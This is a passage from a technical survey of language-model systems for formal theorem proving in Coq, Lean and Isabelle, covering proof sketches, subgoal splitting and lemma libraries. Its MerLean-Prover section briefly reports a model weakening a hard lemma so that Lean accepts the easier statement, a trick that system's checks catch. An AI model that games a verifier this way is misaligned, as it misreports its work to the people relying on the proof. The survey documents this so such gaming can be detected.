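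The bottom row overstates the value of the information because it combines three runs per theorem, and three ordinary runs would probably prove more theorems than a single run. PALM's success rate on CoqGym100, for example, rose from 34% to 52% over 15 runs without any help.

More than 40 theorems in each set were not proved by any of the three versions. Even with a good first split and the right lemmas, GPT-4 and CoqHammer could not prove all of the remaining subgoals for these theorems.

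### Later tests with newer models

Other groups have since run Cobblestone with newer models. Lu and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o on two large sets of theorems in their 2025 paper on choosing between repair strategies. In one set, CoqDev, the prover can't see any lemmas that the human author added in the same change to the project, so it may have to invent them. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 with a limit of ten minutes per theorem. Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-v4-flash on the 71 theorems of PnVRocqLib100 that both systems could process.

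| Model and theorems | Cobblestone | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 1,171 from CoqStoq | 37.2% | One PALM run 35.4%, repair loop with retrieval 35.0% |
| GPT-4o, 1,720 from CoqDev | 30.6% | One PALM run 30.4%, repair loop with retrieval 31.9% |
| GPT-5.2, CoqGym100 | 38% | PALM 48%, whole proofs only 45% |
| GPT-5.2, Wigderson100 | 35% | PALM 39%, whole proofs only 31% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash, 71 from PnVRocqLib100 | 53.5% | RAIN 95.8% |

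With GPT-4o, Cobblestone does barely better than a single PALM run and costs about 13 times as much, at 15.4 cents per theorem. An ordinary repair loop with retrieved lemmas and proofs does about as well as Cobblestone for 5.8 cents per theorem.

Surprisingly, Cobblestone proves fewer theorems with GPT-5.2 than it originally did with GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the time limit, since many of Cobblestone's proofs take several rounds. CoqHammer may be another cause, because it also did worse on its own in their set-up than in the original experiments. A weaker hammer should hurt Cobblestone more than it hurts a model that writes whole proofs.

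Cobblestone did worse than RAIN even though Zhou and colleagues gave it 90 minutes per theorem and RAIN only 30. RAIN lets the model search the whole project and shows it Coq's error messages, and a strong model can make good use of both. Cobblestone's prompts contain no error messages, and the only lemmas they include are from earlier in the same file.

### Proofs that advance without splitting

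Kasibatla and colleagues examined 14 theorems that Cobblestone could not prove even with the extra information. Five have human proofs of at least 20 tactics, while the longest proof Cobblestone found has 24. A long proof need not be a problem if it splits early, because each branch can then be short.

Some proofs hardly split into subgoals. One of the 14 theorems comes from a verified version of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across computers. Its human-written proof uses tactics such as `unfold` and `apply`, which change the goal without dividing it. If GPT-4 writes ten good tactics of this kind and then makes a mistake, Cobblestone can call CoqHammer to finish the proof from there. If CoqHammer fails, Cobblestone has no subgoals to work on, so it starts again from the original goal and loses the ten tactics.

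Zhang and colleagues point out a related limit. Cobblestone gets its subgoals from the tactics in a failed script, mostly `split`, `induction` and `destruct`, but many proofs depend on an intermediate fact that none of these tactics produces. The model can introduce one with `assert`, which states a new claim to prove first, and GPT-4 did so in one of Cobblestone's successful proofs. However, Cobblestone has no step for eliciting such a claim, so a proof that needs one depends on the model happening to write it.

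## Planning the subgoals first: proof sketches and recursion

A model can work from the top down. It first decides which intermediate facts would prove the theorem, then states them formally, and then tries to prove them. Cobblestone instead takes its subgoals from a failed script.

Like GPT-3.5 in the study behind PALM, newer models are often better at such plans than at the details. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for eight complete Coq proofs that the highest degree in a graph equals n after the removal of one node. All eight scripts followed the same sound plan as the human proof, which is to show that this degree is at most n and at least n, but Coq rejected them all. The plan needs about ten auxiliary lemmas and 176 lines of Coq, and each script cited between two and five lemmas that don't exist.

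Even a correct proof in ordinary language does not remove this difficulty. Kung and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro correct informal proofs of the Olympiad problems in Lean-IMO-Bench and asked it to write them in Lean. With 128 attempts per problem, it solved 20.0% of the easier half and 3.3% of the harder half, the same percentages as without the informal proofs.

### From an informal proof to a formal sketch

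*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) illustrates top-down splitting with a competition problem. The task is to prove that if n is a positive integer and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is a whole number, then n = 42. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model with 671 billion parameters, failed to prove this in more than 8,000 attempts. The Hilbert system proved it with one layer of subgoals.

In the informal proof, the first three fractions add up to 41/42, so the whole sum is (41n + 42)/(42n). Since this is a whole number, 42n divides 41n + 42. The quotient must be 1, because twice 42n is more than 41n + 42. So 42n = 41n + 42, which gives n = 42.

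A proof sketch states these steps in Lean and leaves their proofs open. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
theorem find_n (n : ℕ) (pos : 0 < n)
    (whole : (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n : ℚ).den = 1) : n = 42 := by
  have sum_eq : (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n : ℚ)
      = (41*n + 42) / (42*n) := by sorry
  have divides : 42*n ∣ 41*n + 42 := by sorry
  have quotient : ∀ k : ℕ,
      41*n + 42 = k * (42*n) → k = 1 := by sorry
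  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := divides
  have k_one : k = 1 := quotient k (by rw [hk, mul_comm])
  subst k_one
  omega
```

The assumption `whole` is that the sum, in lowest terms, has denominator 1. Each `have` introduces an intermediate fact, and the last four lines derive the theorem from these facts without `sorry`.

The system then turns each placeholder into a separate theorem with the assumptions its proof needs. The theorem for `divides`, for example, gets `sum_eq` as an assumption. A prover can work on these theorems in parallel without reading the rest of the proof. Once the prover has proved them all, the system replaces each `sorry` with a reference to the matching theorem, and Lean checks the complete file.

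### What Lean can check in advance

When Lean compiles the sketch, it checks that the subgoals together imply the theorem. But as with Cobblestone's subgoals, each one may still be false or impossible to prove from its own assumptions.

A mistake during extraction can make a subgoal false. If the system omits the assumption `0 < n` from the theorem for `sum_eq`, the theorem must also hold for n = 0. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so at n = 0 the left side is 41/42 and the right side is 0.

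In other cases the plan itself is wrong. *MechMath* gives an example from the 2025 Putnam competition, where a model had to show that y(π − y)/π ≤ sin y for y between 0 and π/2. The model chose 2y/π as an intermediate bound. The inequality 2y/π ≤ sin y is a known theorem on this interval, which left y(π − y)/π ≤ 2y/π to prove. Together the two inequalities imply the claim, and Lean accepted the sketch, but the second inequality is false for small y. At y = 0.5, its left side is about 0.42 and its right side is about 0.32.

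### The arithmetic of splitting

An invented example shows how much splitting can gain and how much false subgoals can cost. Suppose that each attempt at a complete proof of some theorem succeeds with probability 0.02. The chance that at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 0.28.

Now suppose that a sketch splits the theorem into four subgoals, and that an attempt at any one of them succeeds with probability 0.5. With four attempts per subgoal, the total is still sixteen, and the chance of proving all four subgoals is

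(1 − 0.5^4)^4 ≈ 0.77.

Part of this gain comes from keeping each finished part while working on the others. If a complete proof only required getting the same four parts right in one attempt, it would succeed with probability 0.5^4 ≈ 0.06, and sixteen attempts would have a 0.64 chance of at least one success. The rest comes from assuming that a complete proof is harder than that, since the model also has to find the plan and keep a longer text consistent.

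If each subgoal is true only with probability 0.9, the chance of success falls to

(0.9 × (1 − 0.5^4))^4 ≈ 0.51.

Below a probability of about 0.77, splitting would do worse than sixteen attempts at the whole proof.

These figures ignore the compute needed to write the sketch. They also assume that the subgoals are true or false independently of one another and that all attempts are independent. In practice, a model that has failed on a subgoal once is more likely to fail on it again. In the extreme case, it proves half of all subgoals on every attempt and never proves the other half. The chance of proving all four is then 0.06, however many attempts it makes. Splitting the subgoals it cannot prove into smaller ones might help.

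### From one layer of subgoals to many

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) established the basic method. Codex, an early OpenAI model, turned an informal proof into an Isabelle sketch, and Sledgehammer tried to fill the gaps. If a gap was too hard for Sledgehammer, the method could not split it further. POETRY (2024) made the process recursive. It proves an Isabelle theorem one level at a time, leaving placeholders for the intermediate statements, then proves each of them the same way.

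DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) split proofs into subgoals to produce training data. A large general-purpose model wrote the sketches, a small prover filled the gaps, and the assembled proofs helped train models that write whole proofs. According to figures compiled by Varambally and colleagues, the largest version solved 88.9% of miniF2F with 8,192 attempts per problem, but only 47 of 657 PutnamBench problems with 1,024 attempts each.

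### Hilbert: a reasoner plans, a prover fills in

General-purpose models could already solve about 83% of PutnamBench in ordinary language, while the best public prover models managed 13% in Lean. Hilbert, built by researchers at Apple and the University of California San Diego, combines the two. A general-purpose model, the reasoner, plans the proof, and a specialised model, the prover, writes short Lean proofs. Hilbert works as follows:

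1. The prover writes four complete proofs, and Hilbert stops if Lean accepts one.
2. Otherwise, the reasoner searches mathlib with five queries, writes a detailed informal proof and turns it into a Lean sketch. It corrects the sketch until Lean accepts it.
3. The reasoner extracts every subgoal as a separate theorem. Lean checks that these theorems still imply the original one.
4. The prover makes four attempts at each subgoal.
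5. If all four fail, the reasoner judges whether the subgoal is true. If not, it revises the sketch.
6. If the subgoal seems true, the reasoner tries to write a short proof itself, using library search and Lean's error messages. Hilbert gives up on a faulty proof of more than 30 lines, since its length suggests that the subgoal needs splitting.
7. Hilbert splits any remaining subgoal in the same way, down to five levels.

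Hilbert tries up to four sketches for each theorem. Doing step 4 before step 5 saves money because the prover is cheaper to run than the reasoner, and a valid proof already shows that the subgoal is true.

| Reasoner | Prover | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, four attempts | 74.6% | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 90.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 94.7% | – |
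| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 99.2% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 98.4% | – |

The 70.0% on PutnamBench comes from several runs per problem, and Varambally and colleagues did not track the computation those runs used. Hilbert solved 55.9% with a single run per problem.

Four attempts by the prover alone are a weak baseline for miniF2F. With 8,192 attempts, Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 92.2%, or 225 of the 244 problems, while Hilbert solves 242 with at most about 11,300 model calls on any problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone solves 49.1% in 16,384 attempts. Hilbert's combination of the two models is therefore clearly better than either model alone. The first two levels of splitting are enough for 240 of the miniF2F problems, and deeper recursion adds only two more.

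Replacing the reasoner makes more difference than replacing the prover, especially on PutnamBench. The failed runs there suggest this is because the weaker reasoner rarely got as far as producing subgoals to prove. When gpt-oss-120b was the reasoner, 87% of failed runs ended because it could not produce a usable sketch, and only 1% ended at the short proofs of subgoals. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, 27% ended at the sketch and 45% at the short proofs.

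Retrieval raised the number of miniF2F problems solved by three with either prover. With Goedel-Prover-V2, it also cut the average number of reasoner calls from 862 to 548 on the problems that needed splitting, partly because fewer attempts failed over a wrong theorem name.

Splitting proofs into subgoals lets Hilbert produce proofs far longer than a model could write in one go. Its proofs for PutnamBench average 1,454 lines, and the longest has 15,306. A few problems account for most of the computation. Successful single runs took a median of 817 model calls but an average of 5,352.

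### LEAP: sharing subgoals between plans

In Hilbert, each subgoal belongs to one sketch. If Hilbert abandons that sketch and a later one requires the same fact, Hilbert may have to prove the fact again. LEAP, which Kung and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Los Angeles built in 2026, stores all goals and sketches in one shared graph. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro for every role, without a specialised prover.

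The graph is an AND-OR graph. A goal is an OR node because one direct proof or one successful decomposition proves it. A decomposition is an AND node because all of its subgoals need proofs. Suppose one sketch derives a theorem from lemmas A and B, and another derives it from B and C. If LEAP proves B but fails to prove A, it can switch to the second sketch and only has to prove C. A system that stores its sketches as a tree would have two copies of B and might prove both.

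Having two sketches also helps if some subgoals are false. In the invented example, a sketch succeeded with probability 0.51. Two independent sketches with 16 attempts each would have a 0.76 chance of at least one success, compared with 0.48 for 32 attempts at the whole proof.

LEAP first attempts a direct proof of each goal and revises it using Lean's error messages. If this fails, Gemini writes an informal plan, called a blueprint, and turns it into a Lean sketch. Only the proposed lemmas may contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean checks that the lemmas imply the goal, and Gemini reviews whether they are relevant and easier to prove than the goal. LEAP also rejects a sketch that would create a cycle in the dependency graph, since two lemmas could otherwise depend on each other. It then explores the graph depth-first and backtracks when a branch looks unpromising.

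A blueprint may include lemmas that the current sketch does not need but later steps might. LEAP keeps these lemmas in the graph so that a subgoal several levels down can use them.

Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on the 60 problems of Lean-IMO-Bench, 30 in the Basic set and 30 in the Advanced set. Every system had two runs per problem, except for the 128 whole proofs in the first row.

| System | Basic | Advanced |
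|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 whole proofs | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Hilbert with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.6% | 6.6% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP | 83.3% | 56.7% |

Sharing lemmas raises the total from 34 problems to 42. The gain is larger on the Advanced set, where proofs are longer and the same fact is more likely to come up twice. Kung and colleagues compared only two runs of each version, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

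Splitting a theorem into subgoals does not guarantee better results than simple repair. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36.6% of the Basic set by writing one proof for each theorem and revising it up to 20 times, the same share as Hilbert. LEAP without shared lemmas solved twice as many, so how a system plans and reviews its sketches must matter a great deal.

The review guards against sketches that are valid but useless, such as one that simply restates the theorem as a lemma. Lean accepts such a sketch, and the lemma is true if the theorem is, but the problem is no easier. LEAP did something similar on Putnam problem A5 when Kung and colleagues switched off the review. It replaced the terms in a goal with their definitions, then proposed a lemma that put the original terms back. The lemma was identical to the goal two levels above, but LEAP treated it as new and repeated the same steps until its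 budget ran out. It failed on A5 in all eight runs without the review but succeeded within two runs with it. Kung and colleagues made this comparison only on A5.

LEAP solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in two runs, taking a reported 822 minutes in total. Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all 12, in 3,889 minutes, but it used different models. Hilbert with Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four when Kung and colleagues allowed it up to seven days per run. *MechMath* reports that the same combination solved one with a spending limit of $100 for most problems.

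### Splitting only where the proof breaks

A sketch written in advance may contain subgoals for steps that the model could have proved without help. MechMath avoids this by splitting a proof only where repair has failed. It plans in ordinary language, like Hilbert, but then writes a complete Lean proof and corrects it for up to four rounds.

MechMath then replaces the parts that still fail with `sorry`, one at a time, starting with the innermost error. It recompiles the file after each replacement, which clears any errors caused only by the replaced part. Replacing every reported error at once would throw away correct lines. On miniF2F, MechMath kept an average of 74.5% of the lines in the original proof.

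*MechMath* tests whether this helps by comparing three methods on the first four Putnam 2025 problems, with a limit of 128 model calls per method on each problem. Writing new Lean proofs from an informal solution solved none of them, repeated repair solved three, and MechMath solved all four. On the simplest problem, repair and MechMath cost about the same. On A4, repair took 126 calls and $55.70, while MechMath took 88 calls and $19.90. Four problems are too few for a firm comparison, but the pattern makes sense, since a repair loop on a long proof sends the model a longer history each time.

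### Catching false subgoals

A false subgoal can waste the whole budget, because no number of attempts will prove it. Systems differ in when they check for false subgoals. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) has a model judge every step of the informal plan for soundness and for how hard it will be in Lean, before writing any sketch. MechMath checks each subgoal after extracting it and before trying to prove it. Hilbert checks only after its prover has failed.

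MerLean-Prover (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026), which is built on Claude Opus 4.7, also splits a lemma only after failing to prove it. It keeps a shared plan that lists every lemma with its dependencies. If the model cannot prove a lemma, a fresh copy that hasn't seen the earlier reasoning judges whether the lemma is true. If so, another copy decides whether to split it. Otherwise, MerLean-Prover changes the plan and reopens every later lemma that depends on the false one.

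MerLean-Prover also compares each finished lemma with its statement in the plan. A model can make a hard lemma provable by weakening it, and Lean will accept the proof of the weaker statement.

Both problems came up when MerLean-Prover proved a theorem by Burnside about groups of permutations. One lemma compiled without errors, but the model had weakened it, so MerLean-Prover rejected the result and changed the plan. A later check showed that another lemma was false because it lacked an assumption. By the end, the plan had grown from 6 statements to 32.

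MerLean-Prover proved 10 of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, a benchmark at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, at an average cost of $118 per solved theorem. The best earlier open-source system had proved eight. Li and colleagues did not test MerLean-Prover without the checks, so how much the checks contributed to this result is unknown. Recursion can also make a plan much larger and a run much slower. For one theorem, runs usually produced plans of about 16 statements and took under four hours, but one run produced a plan of 58 statements and took 17 hours.

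All of these checks rely on a model's judgement, which can accept a false subgoal or reject a true one. A formal proof that a subgoal is false is conclusive. In ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), the Lean prover tries both to prove and to disprove each lemma, and a disproof sends the sketch back for revision. To train the model that writes the sketches, the developers used a method that needs less computation. A second model checks the lemmas by reasoning in ordinary language, and a sketch with any invalid lemma counts as a failure.

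Trying to formally disprove subgoals may catch few false ones that other checks miss. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) describes a prover for TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems. The prover tried to prove the negation of every subgoal, but on the benchmark this caught no false subgoals that its existing checks hadn't already rejected.

*MechMath* reports how often its own checks found a problem with a subgoal:

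| Benchmark | Logically flawed | Wrongly extracted |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 1.23% | 0.00% |
| Putnam 2025 | 1.22% | 3.05% |
| IMO 2025 | 1.49% | 4.85% |
| ProverBench, number theory | 7.05% | 1.92% |

A logically flawed subgoal is one that is false or does not follow from its assumptions. A wrongly extracted subgoal no longer matches the gap it came from. The same model that planned the proofs made these judgements, so the true rates may be higher. The reported rates also leave out flaws that MechMath caught earlier, because it accepts an informal proof only after three separate evaluations find it correct.

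ProverBench probably has the highest rate of flawed subgoals because some of its theorems are false. *MechMath* reports errors in four of the 40. One claims that a certain product leaves remainder 4 when divided by a prime p, but for p = 3 the product is 2. True subgoals cannot imply a false theorem, so every sketch that Lean accepts for such a theorem contains at least one false subgoal.

On the competition problems, the rates of false subgoals are far below the 10% in the invented example, but the chance that a proof contains one grows with its length. If 1.2% of subgoals are false, independently of one another, a proof with four subgoals has about a 5% chance of containing a false one. With 30 subgoals, the number in MechMath's proof of Putnam problem B1, the chance is about 30%.

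## Lemma libraries that grow across problems: LEGO-Prover and its successors

LEAP lets different plans for one theorem share their lemmas, but it starts the next theorem with an empty graph. A lemma library stores lemmas that a system has proved so that it can use them on other problems. The proof assistant has already checked every lemma in the library, so a later proof can use one without proving it again.

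A lemma library saves work only if later problems need the same lemmas, and many subgoals are too specific for that. In the proof that n = 42, one subgoal was that 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n equals (41n + 42)/(42n), which hardly any other theorem will need. Systems with a library therefore try to generalise their lemmas, and some also discard unused ones.

### How LEGO-Prover fills its library

In *LEGO-Prover* (2023), Wang, Xin and colleagues describe a system for Isabelle with two parts that run at the same time. The prover works on the problems, and the evolver works on the library. Both prompt GPT-3.5.

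The prover handles each attempt in three steps:

1. The informal solver writes a solution in ordinary language. In some experiments a human-written proof takes its place.
2. The decomposer rewrites this solution as a sequence of small steps, closer to the structure of an Isabelle proof. It also proposes formal statements of lemmas that might help, called requests.
3. The formalizer receives the problem, the rewritten solution and a few lemmas from the library, four on the test set and six on the validation set. It writes a complete Isabelle file, which may state and prove new lemmas before the main theorem.

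If a tactic in this file fails, LEGO-Prover tries 11 standard tactics and Sledgehammer in its place. Every lemma that Isabelle accepts then goes into the library, and the failed ones become requests.

Lemmas from the prover tend to fit only the problem they were written for, so the evolver tries to produce more useful ones in two ways. Its request solver picks a rarely tried request, retrieves three related lemmas and prompts GPT-3.5 for a proof. Its directional transformer picks a rarely changed lemma and prompts the model for a new version, which may extend the lemma to more dimensions, isolate its key idea, replace constants with parameters or make it more complex. The evolver keeps a result only if Isabelle accepts it and its text differs enough from the lemmas already in the library.

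Three searchable stores connect the two parts.

| Store | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lemmas | Statements with their Isabelle proofs | Material for the formalizer and the evolver |
| Requests | Statements without a proof | Tasks for the request solver, search queries for the formalizer |
| Problems | The formal statements of the benchmark problems | Hints to the evolver about which lemmas would be useful |

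The third store gives the evolver access to the problems that the prover is trying to solve. This matters for interpreting the results, because the evolver can produce a lemma that fits just one of those problems.

### A gain of eight problems

With 100 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover solved 57.0% of the miniF2F validation set and 50.0% of the test set. The best earlier results for Isabelle were 48.0% and 45.5%. The 57.0% combines two runs, one with human-written informal proofs (55.3%) and one with informal proofs by GPT-4 (52.4%). The 50.0% on the test set used human-written proofs, and with GPT-4's proofs LEGO-Prover solved 45.5%, the same as the earlier method.

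The library grew to 22,532 lemmas. About half came from the directional transformer, 38% from the request solver and 11% from the prover.

To measure the library's effect, Wang, Xin and colleagues ran the prover without it on the validation set, with 50 attempts per problem. The success rate fell from 50.4% (123 problems) to 47.1% (115 problems). The gap widened as the library grew, which they took as evidence that the lemmas helped. However, the version without the library also lacked the evolver, so it used much less computation for the same number of attempts.

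Wang, Xin and colleagues also read the successful proofs from the validation set. Retrieved lemmas had helped with about 32 of the 135 solved problems (24%). In half of these, the formalizer copied a lemma into its file, and in the rest it wrote a new lemma modelled on a retrieved one.

One of the copied lemmas is that x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2 for every positive x. It helped to solve a problem that required proving 2 − √2 ≥ 2 − x − 1/(2x), which is the same inequality rearranged. The lemma was therefore the whole solution, not a step towards it, and could be used in few other proofs.

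The example of imitation looks more like learning. The problem is to show that the product of (4k + 4)/(4k), for k from 1 to 501, equals 502. The library supplied a lemma about a different product, 4 · 8 · … · 4n = 4ⁿ · n!, which was proved by induction. The formalizer wrote a new lemma about products of the form (ak + a)/(ak) and proved it by a similar induction.

### One lemma in two proofs

Neither example shows that a lemma helped with more than one problem. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) therefore distinguish use from reuse in *Library Learning Doesn't*. A system uses a lemma if the lemma appears in at least one solution, and reuses it n times if it appears in n + 1 solutions. Lemmas that each appear in only one solution may help to solve problems, but they do not carry knowledge from one problem to another.

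They applied this definition to the logs released by LEGO-Prover's developers, which cover the four runs on the validation and test sets. Only 1,233 lemmas, about 6% of the total, were in the formalizer's prompt when it solved a problem. Just one appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. A search for lemma names alone, which also finds lemmas that the model had edited, found six names in two solutions each and none in more than two.

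These logs contain only the final, successful attempt at each problem, and they do not show whether the evolver used old lemmas to prove new ones. To test for all forms of sharing at once, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each problem its own stores, so that no lemma could pass from one problem to another. On 12 validation problems with GPT-4o-mini, this version solved only one fewer than the original. The test is weak because a library has little chance to help with so few problems.

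If sharing lemmas across problems is not what helps LEGO-Prover, the evolver may help by giving it more chances to solve each problem. Lemmas that the prover fails to prove become requests, and the evolver tries them again. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest that this is a form of self-correction, much like a repair loop.

### Looking for partial reuse

A model might reuse a lemma without copying it, as in the example with the two products. In a second paper, *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) looked for such cases in new runs of LEGO-Prover. They use the term "soft use" for cases where a solution contains an edited version of a lemma.

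They measure it by comparing the text of the lemma with the text of the solution. If a lemma has N words and symbols, and at least d of them must change or disappear before the rest occur in the solution in the same order, then

soft use = 1 − d/N.

Extra text in between does not lower the score, since a lemma is usually only a small part of a solution. A score of 1 means the solution contains the whole lemma. If six of a lemma's 20 words and symbols have to change, the score is 0.7.

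Some overlap is inevitable, because all Isabelle proofs share words such as `have` and `simp`. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore compared the lemmas that the formalizer had received with lemmas from the same library that it had not received, and with unrelated lemmas written by people. The lemmas it had received were more likely to score highly in at least one solution, which is evidence that the formalizer used them. But they were no more likely than the library's other lemmas to score highly in two solutions.

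The results for exact copies were similar. GPT-4o-mini produced 189 successful proofs over three runs on the full test set. In 13 of them, the formalizer had copied a lemma word for word, but it never copied the same lemma into two proofs. One lemma name appeared in two proofs, but in the second it was part of a faulty step that LEGO-Prover's automatic corrections replaced. The runs with GPT-4o and o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, showed no reuse either, although they covered far fewer problems.

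The soft-use measure compares text, so a solution that borrows a lemma's idea but changes its variables and tactics gets a low score. The measure could therefore miss some of the help that a worked example gives.

### The advantage disappears at equal cost

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared LEGO-Prover with Draft, Sketch, and Prove, which has no library. They first gave both systems the same number of attempts, as earlier comparisons had done. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and 14 times as much with o3-mini, because it included the decomposer's work and a share of the evolver's. The researchers then reduced the number of LEGO-Prover attempts until the two systems' costs matched.

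| Model and test problems | Draft, Sketch, and Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all 244 | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 49 | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, 24 | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o, 12 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 24 | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| o3-mini, 12 | 19.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% |

With equal attempts, LEGO-Prover leads in every row but the first. At equal cost, it is level or behind.

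Cutting LEGO-Prover's runs short might be unfair to it, since its library needs time to grow, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also tried extending the baseline's runs instead. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the baseline matched or beat LEGO-Prover throughout. They could not afford a comparable extension with o3-mini.

The re-runs could not exactly repeat the original experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn the versions of GPT-3.5 that LEGO-Prover used. GPT-4o-mini, although generally the better model, solved only 25.8% of the test set with human-written informal proofs, compared with 50.0% for the original system. A check found no sign that the prompts caused this gap, which remains unexplained. The other two models ran only on small parts of the test set to limit costs. These results cannot rule out that the library helped in the original runs. But the original logs also contain almost no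 reuse, and the original comparison did not account for the evolver's computation.

They also don't show that lemma libraries can't work. The problems in miniF2F are varied, and Isabelle's library may already contain most of what they have in common. Later systems have used problems that are more alike.

### DreamProver: fewer and more general lemmas

*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is meant to avoid LEGO-Prover's weaknesses. Xujie Si, who co-authored both re-examinations, also helped to develop it. DreamProver builds a separate Lean library for each area of mathematics from about 100 training problems, then keeps the library fixed during testing on other problems. Each library starts empty and goes through five cycles, each with a wake stage and a sleep stage.

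In the wake stage, DreamProver tries to prove the training problems with its current library. If a direct proof fails, it writes a sketch and turns the gaps into smaller theorems, up to three levels deep. It collects the theorems it proves directly, since these may point to a useful general lemma.

The sleep stage turns this collection into a short list of lemmas:

1. A language model describes each theorem in ordinary language, including its topic and the facts that might help to prove it.
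2. A clustering algorithm groups theorems with similar descriptions.
3. For each group, the model proposes general lemmas that could help to prove its members. DreamProver discards a lemma if its logical structure is too different from theirs.
4. DreamProver drops near-duplicates and tries to prove the remaining lemmas.
5. When the library is full, DreamProver removes the lemmas that it has used least.

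DreamProver looks at a whole group of theorems, which makes it easier to see what several of them have in common, whereas LEGO-Prover's evolver generalises one lemma at a time. Pruning keeps every library below 100 lemmas, so each prompt can include the full library, and DreamProver needs no retrieval step that could miss the right lemma.

Many of the resulting lemmas are textbook facts. The inequalities library contains Schur's inequality and Nesbitt's inequality (a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) ≥ 3/2 for positive a, b and c). The number theory library contains Euclid's lemma and the infinitude of primes, both of which mathlib already has. Part of the libraries' value may therefore come from reminding the model of relevant facts rather than from adding new ones.

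Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested different versions of the library on 154 inequality problems, with GPT-5.3-Codex as the model.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| DreamProver | 104 |
| One pass instead of repeated cycles | 76 |
| One pass, without clustering | 53 |
| No library | 55 |
| Retrieval from a large library, similar to LEGO-Prover | 61 |

The full library nearly doubles the number of problems DreamProver solves, while a large, unsorted one is no better than none. DreamProver's gain over Hilbert is smaller. Hilbert, with the same general-purpose model and at most two levels of splitting, solved 89 problems, which is more than DreamProver solves without its library but fewer than it solves with it.

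### How often DreamProver's lemmas recur

Zhang, Sun and colleagues report that DreamProver reuses 58% of its lemmas on average, counting a lemma as reused if it appears in the solution to at least one test problem. The stricter definition counts only appearances after the first. Subtracting the number of lemmas used from the total number of uses gives an upper limit on this stricter count, since one proof might use a lemma twice.

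| Area | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used | Total uses | Uses per used lemma | Reuses, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 2.7 | 58 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 1.3 | 8 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 1.2 | 4 |

Lemmas are often reused for inequalities but rarely for number theory or combinatorics. At least 21 of the 29 number theory lemmas were used only once, as were at least 15 of the 19 combinatorics lemmas.

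The stricter definition is somewhat harsh on DreamProver, though. Its lemmas come from training problems, so even one use on a test problem shows that a lemma carried over to a new theorem. LEGO-Prover built its library while trying to solve the target problems, so a single use may only mean that a lemma helped with the problem it came from.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues also report that DreamProver needed 48% fewer output tokens than Hilbert. This figure excludes the tokens used to build the libraries, which they list separately. On inequalities, they report that Hilbert used an average of 0.73 million tokens per test problem, while DreamProver used 0.51 million, plus 0.29 million per training problem to build the library. With 100 training and 154 test problems, the totals are about 112 million tokens for Hilbert and 108 million for DreamProver. The same calculation for number theory gives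 122 million for Hilbert and 115 million for DreamProver. In combinatorics, which has only 43 test problems, DreamProver used more tokens than Hilbert, 36 million against 25 million.

So for test sets of this size, the libraries save few or no tokens overall. They would save more over a longer series of problems, because DreamProver builds each library only once. The 29 million tokens used for building also don't easily explain the increase from 55 to 104 solved inequalities, because they would have given the version without a library about 0.19 million more tokens per test problem.

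DreamProver also did much better than a model alone in areas that mathlib covers poorly. GPT-5.3-Codex alone proved 59 of 122 theorems from machine learning theory, with 32 attempts at each, while DreamProver proved 95 using the same model. DreamProver could also split these theorems into subgoals, so its library may not account for the whole difference.

### ProofEvolve: saving parts of unfinished proofs

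An unsuccessful attempt at a hard theorem can still contain many proved subgoals. *ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is a Lean system that extracts lemmas from these subgoals and keeps them for other theorems. Like LEAP, it records each attempt as an AND-OR graph. It keeps several different graphs per theorem and continues more often from those with more progress.

To measure progress, it gives every goal a score called verified closure. The score is 1 if Lean has accepted a proof of the goal, and 0 if the goal is unproved and has no decomposition yet. Otherwise it is the score of the best decomposition, where

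score of a decomposition = average score of its subgoals.

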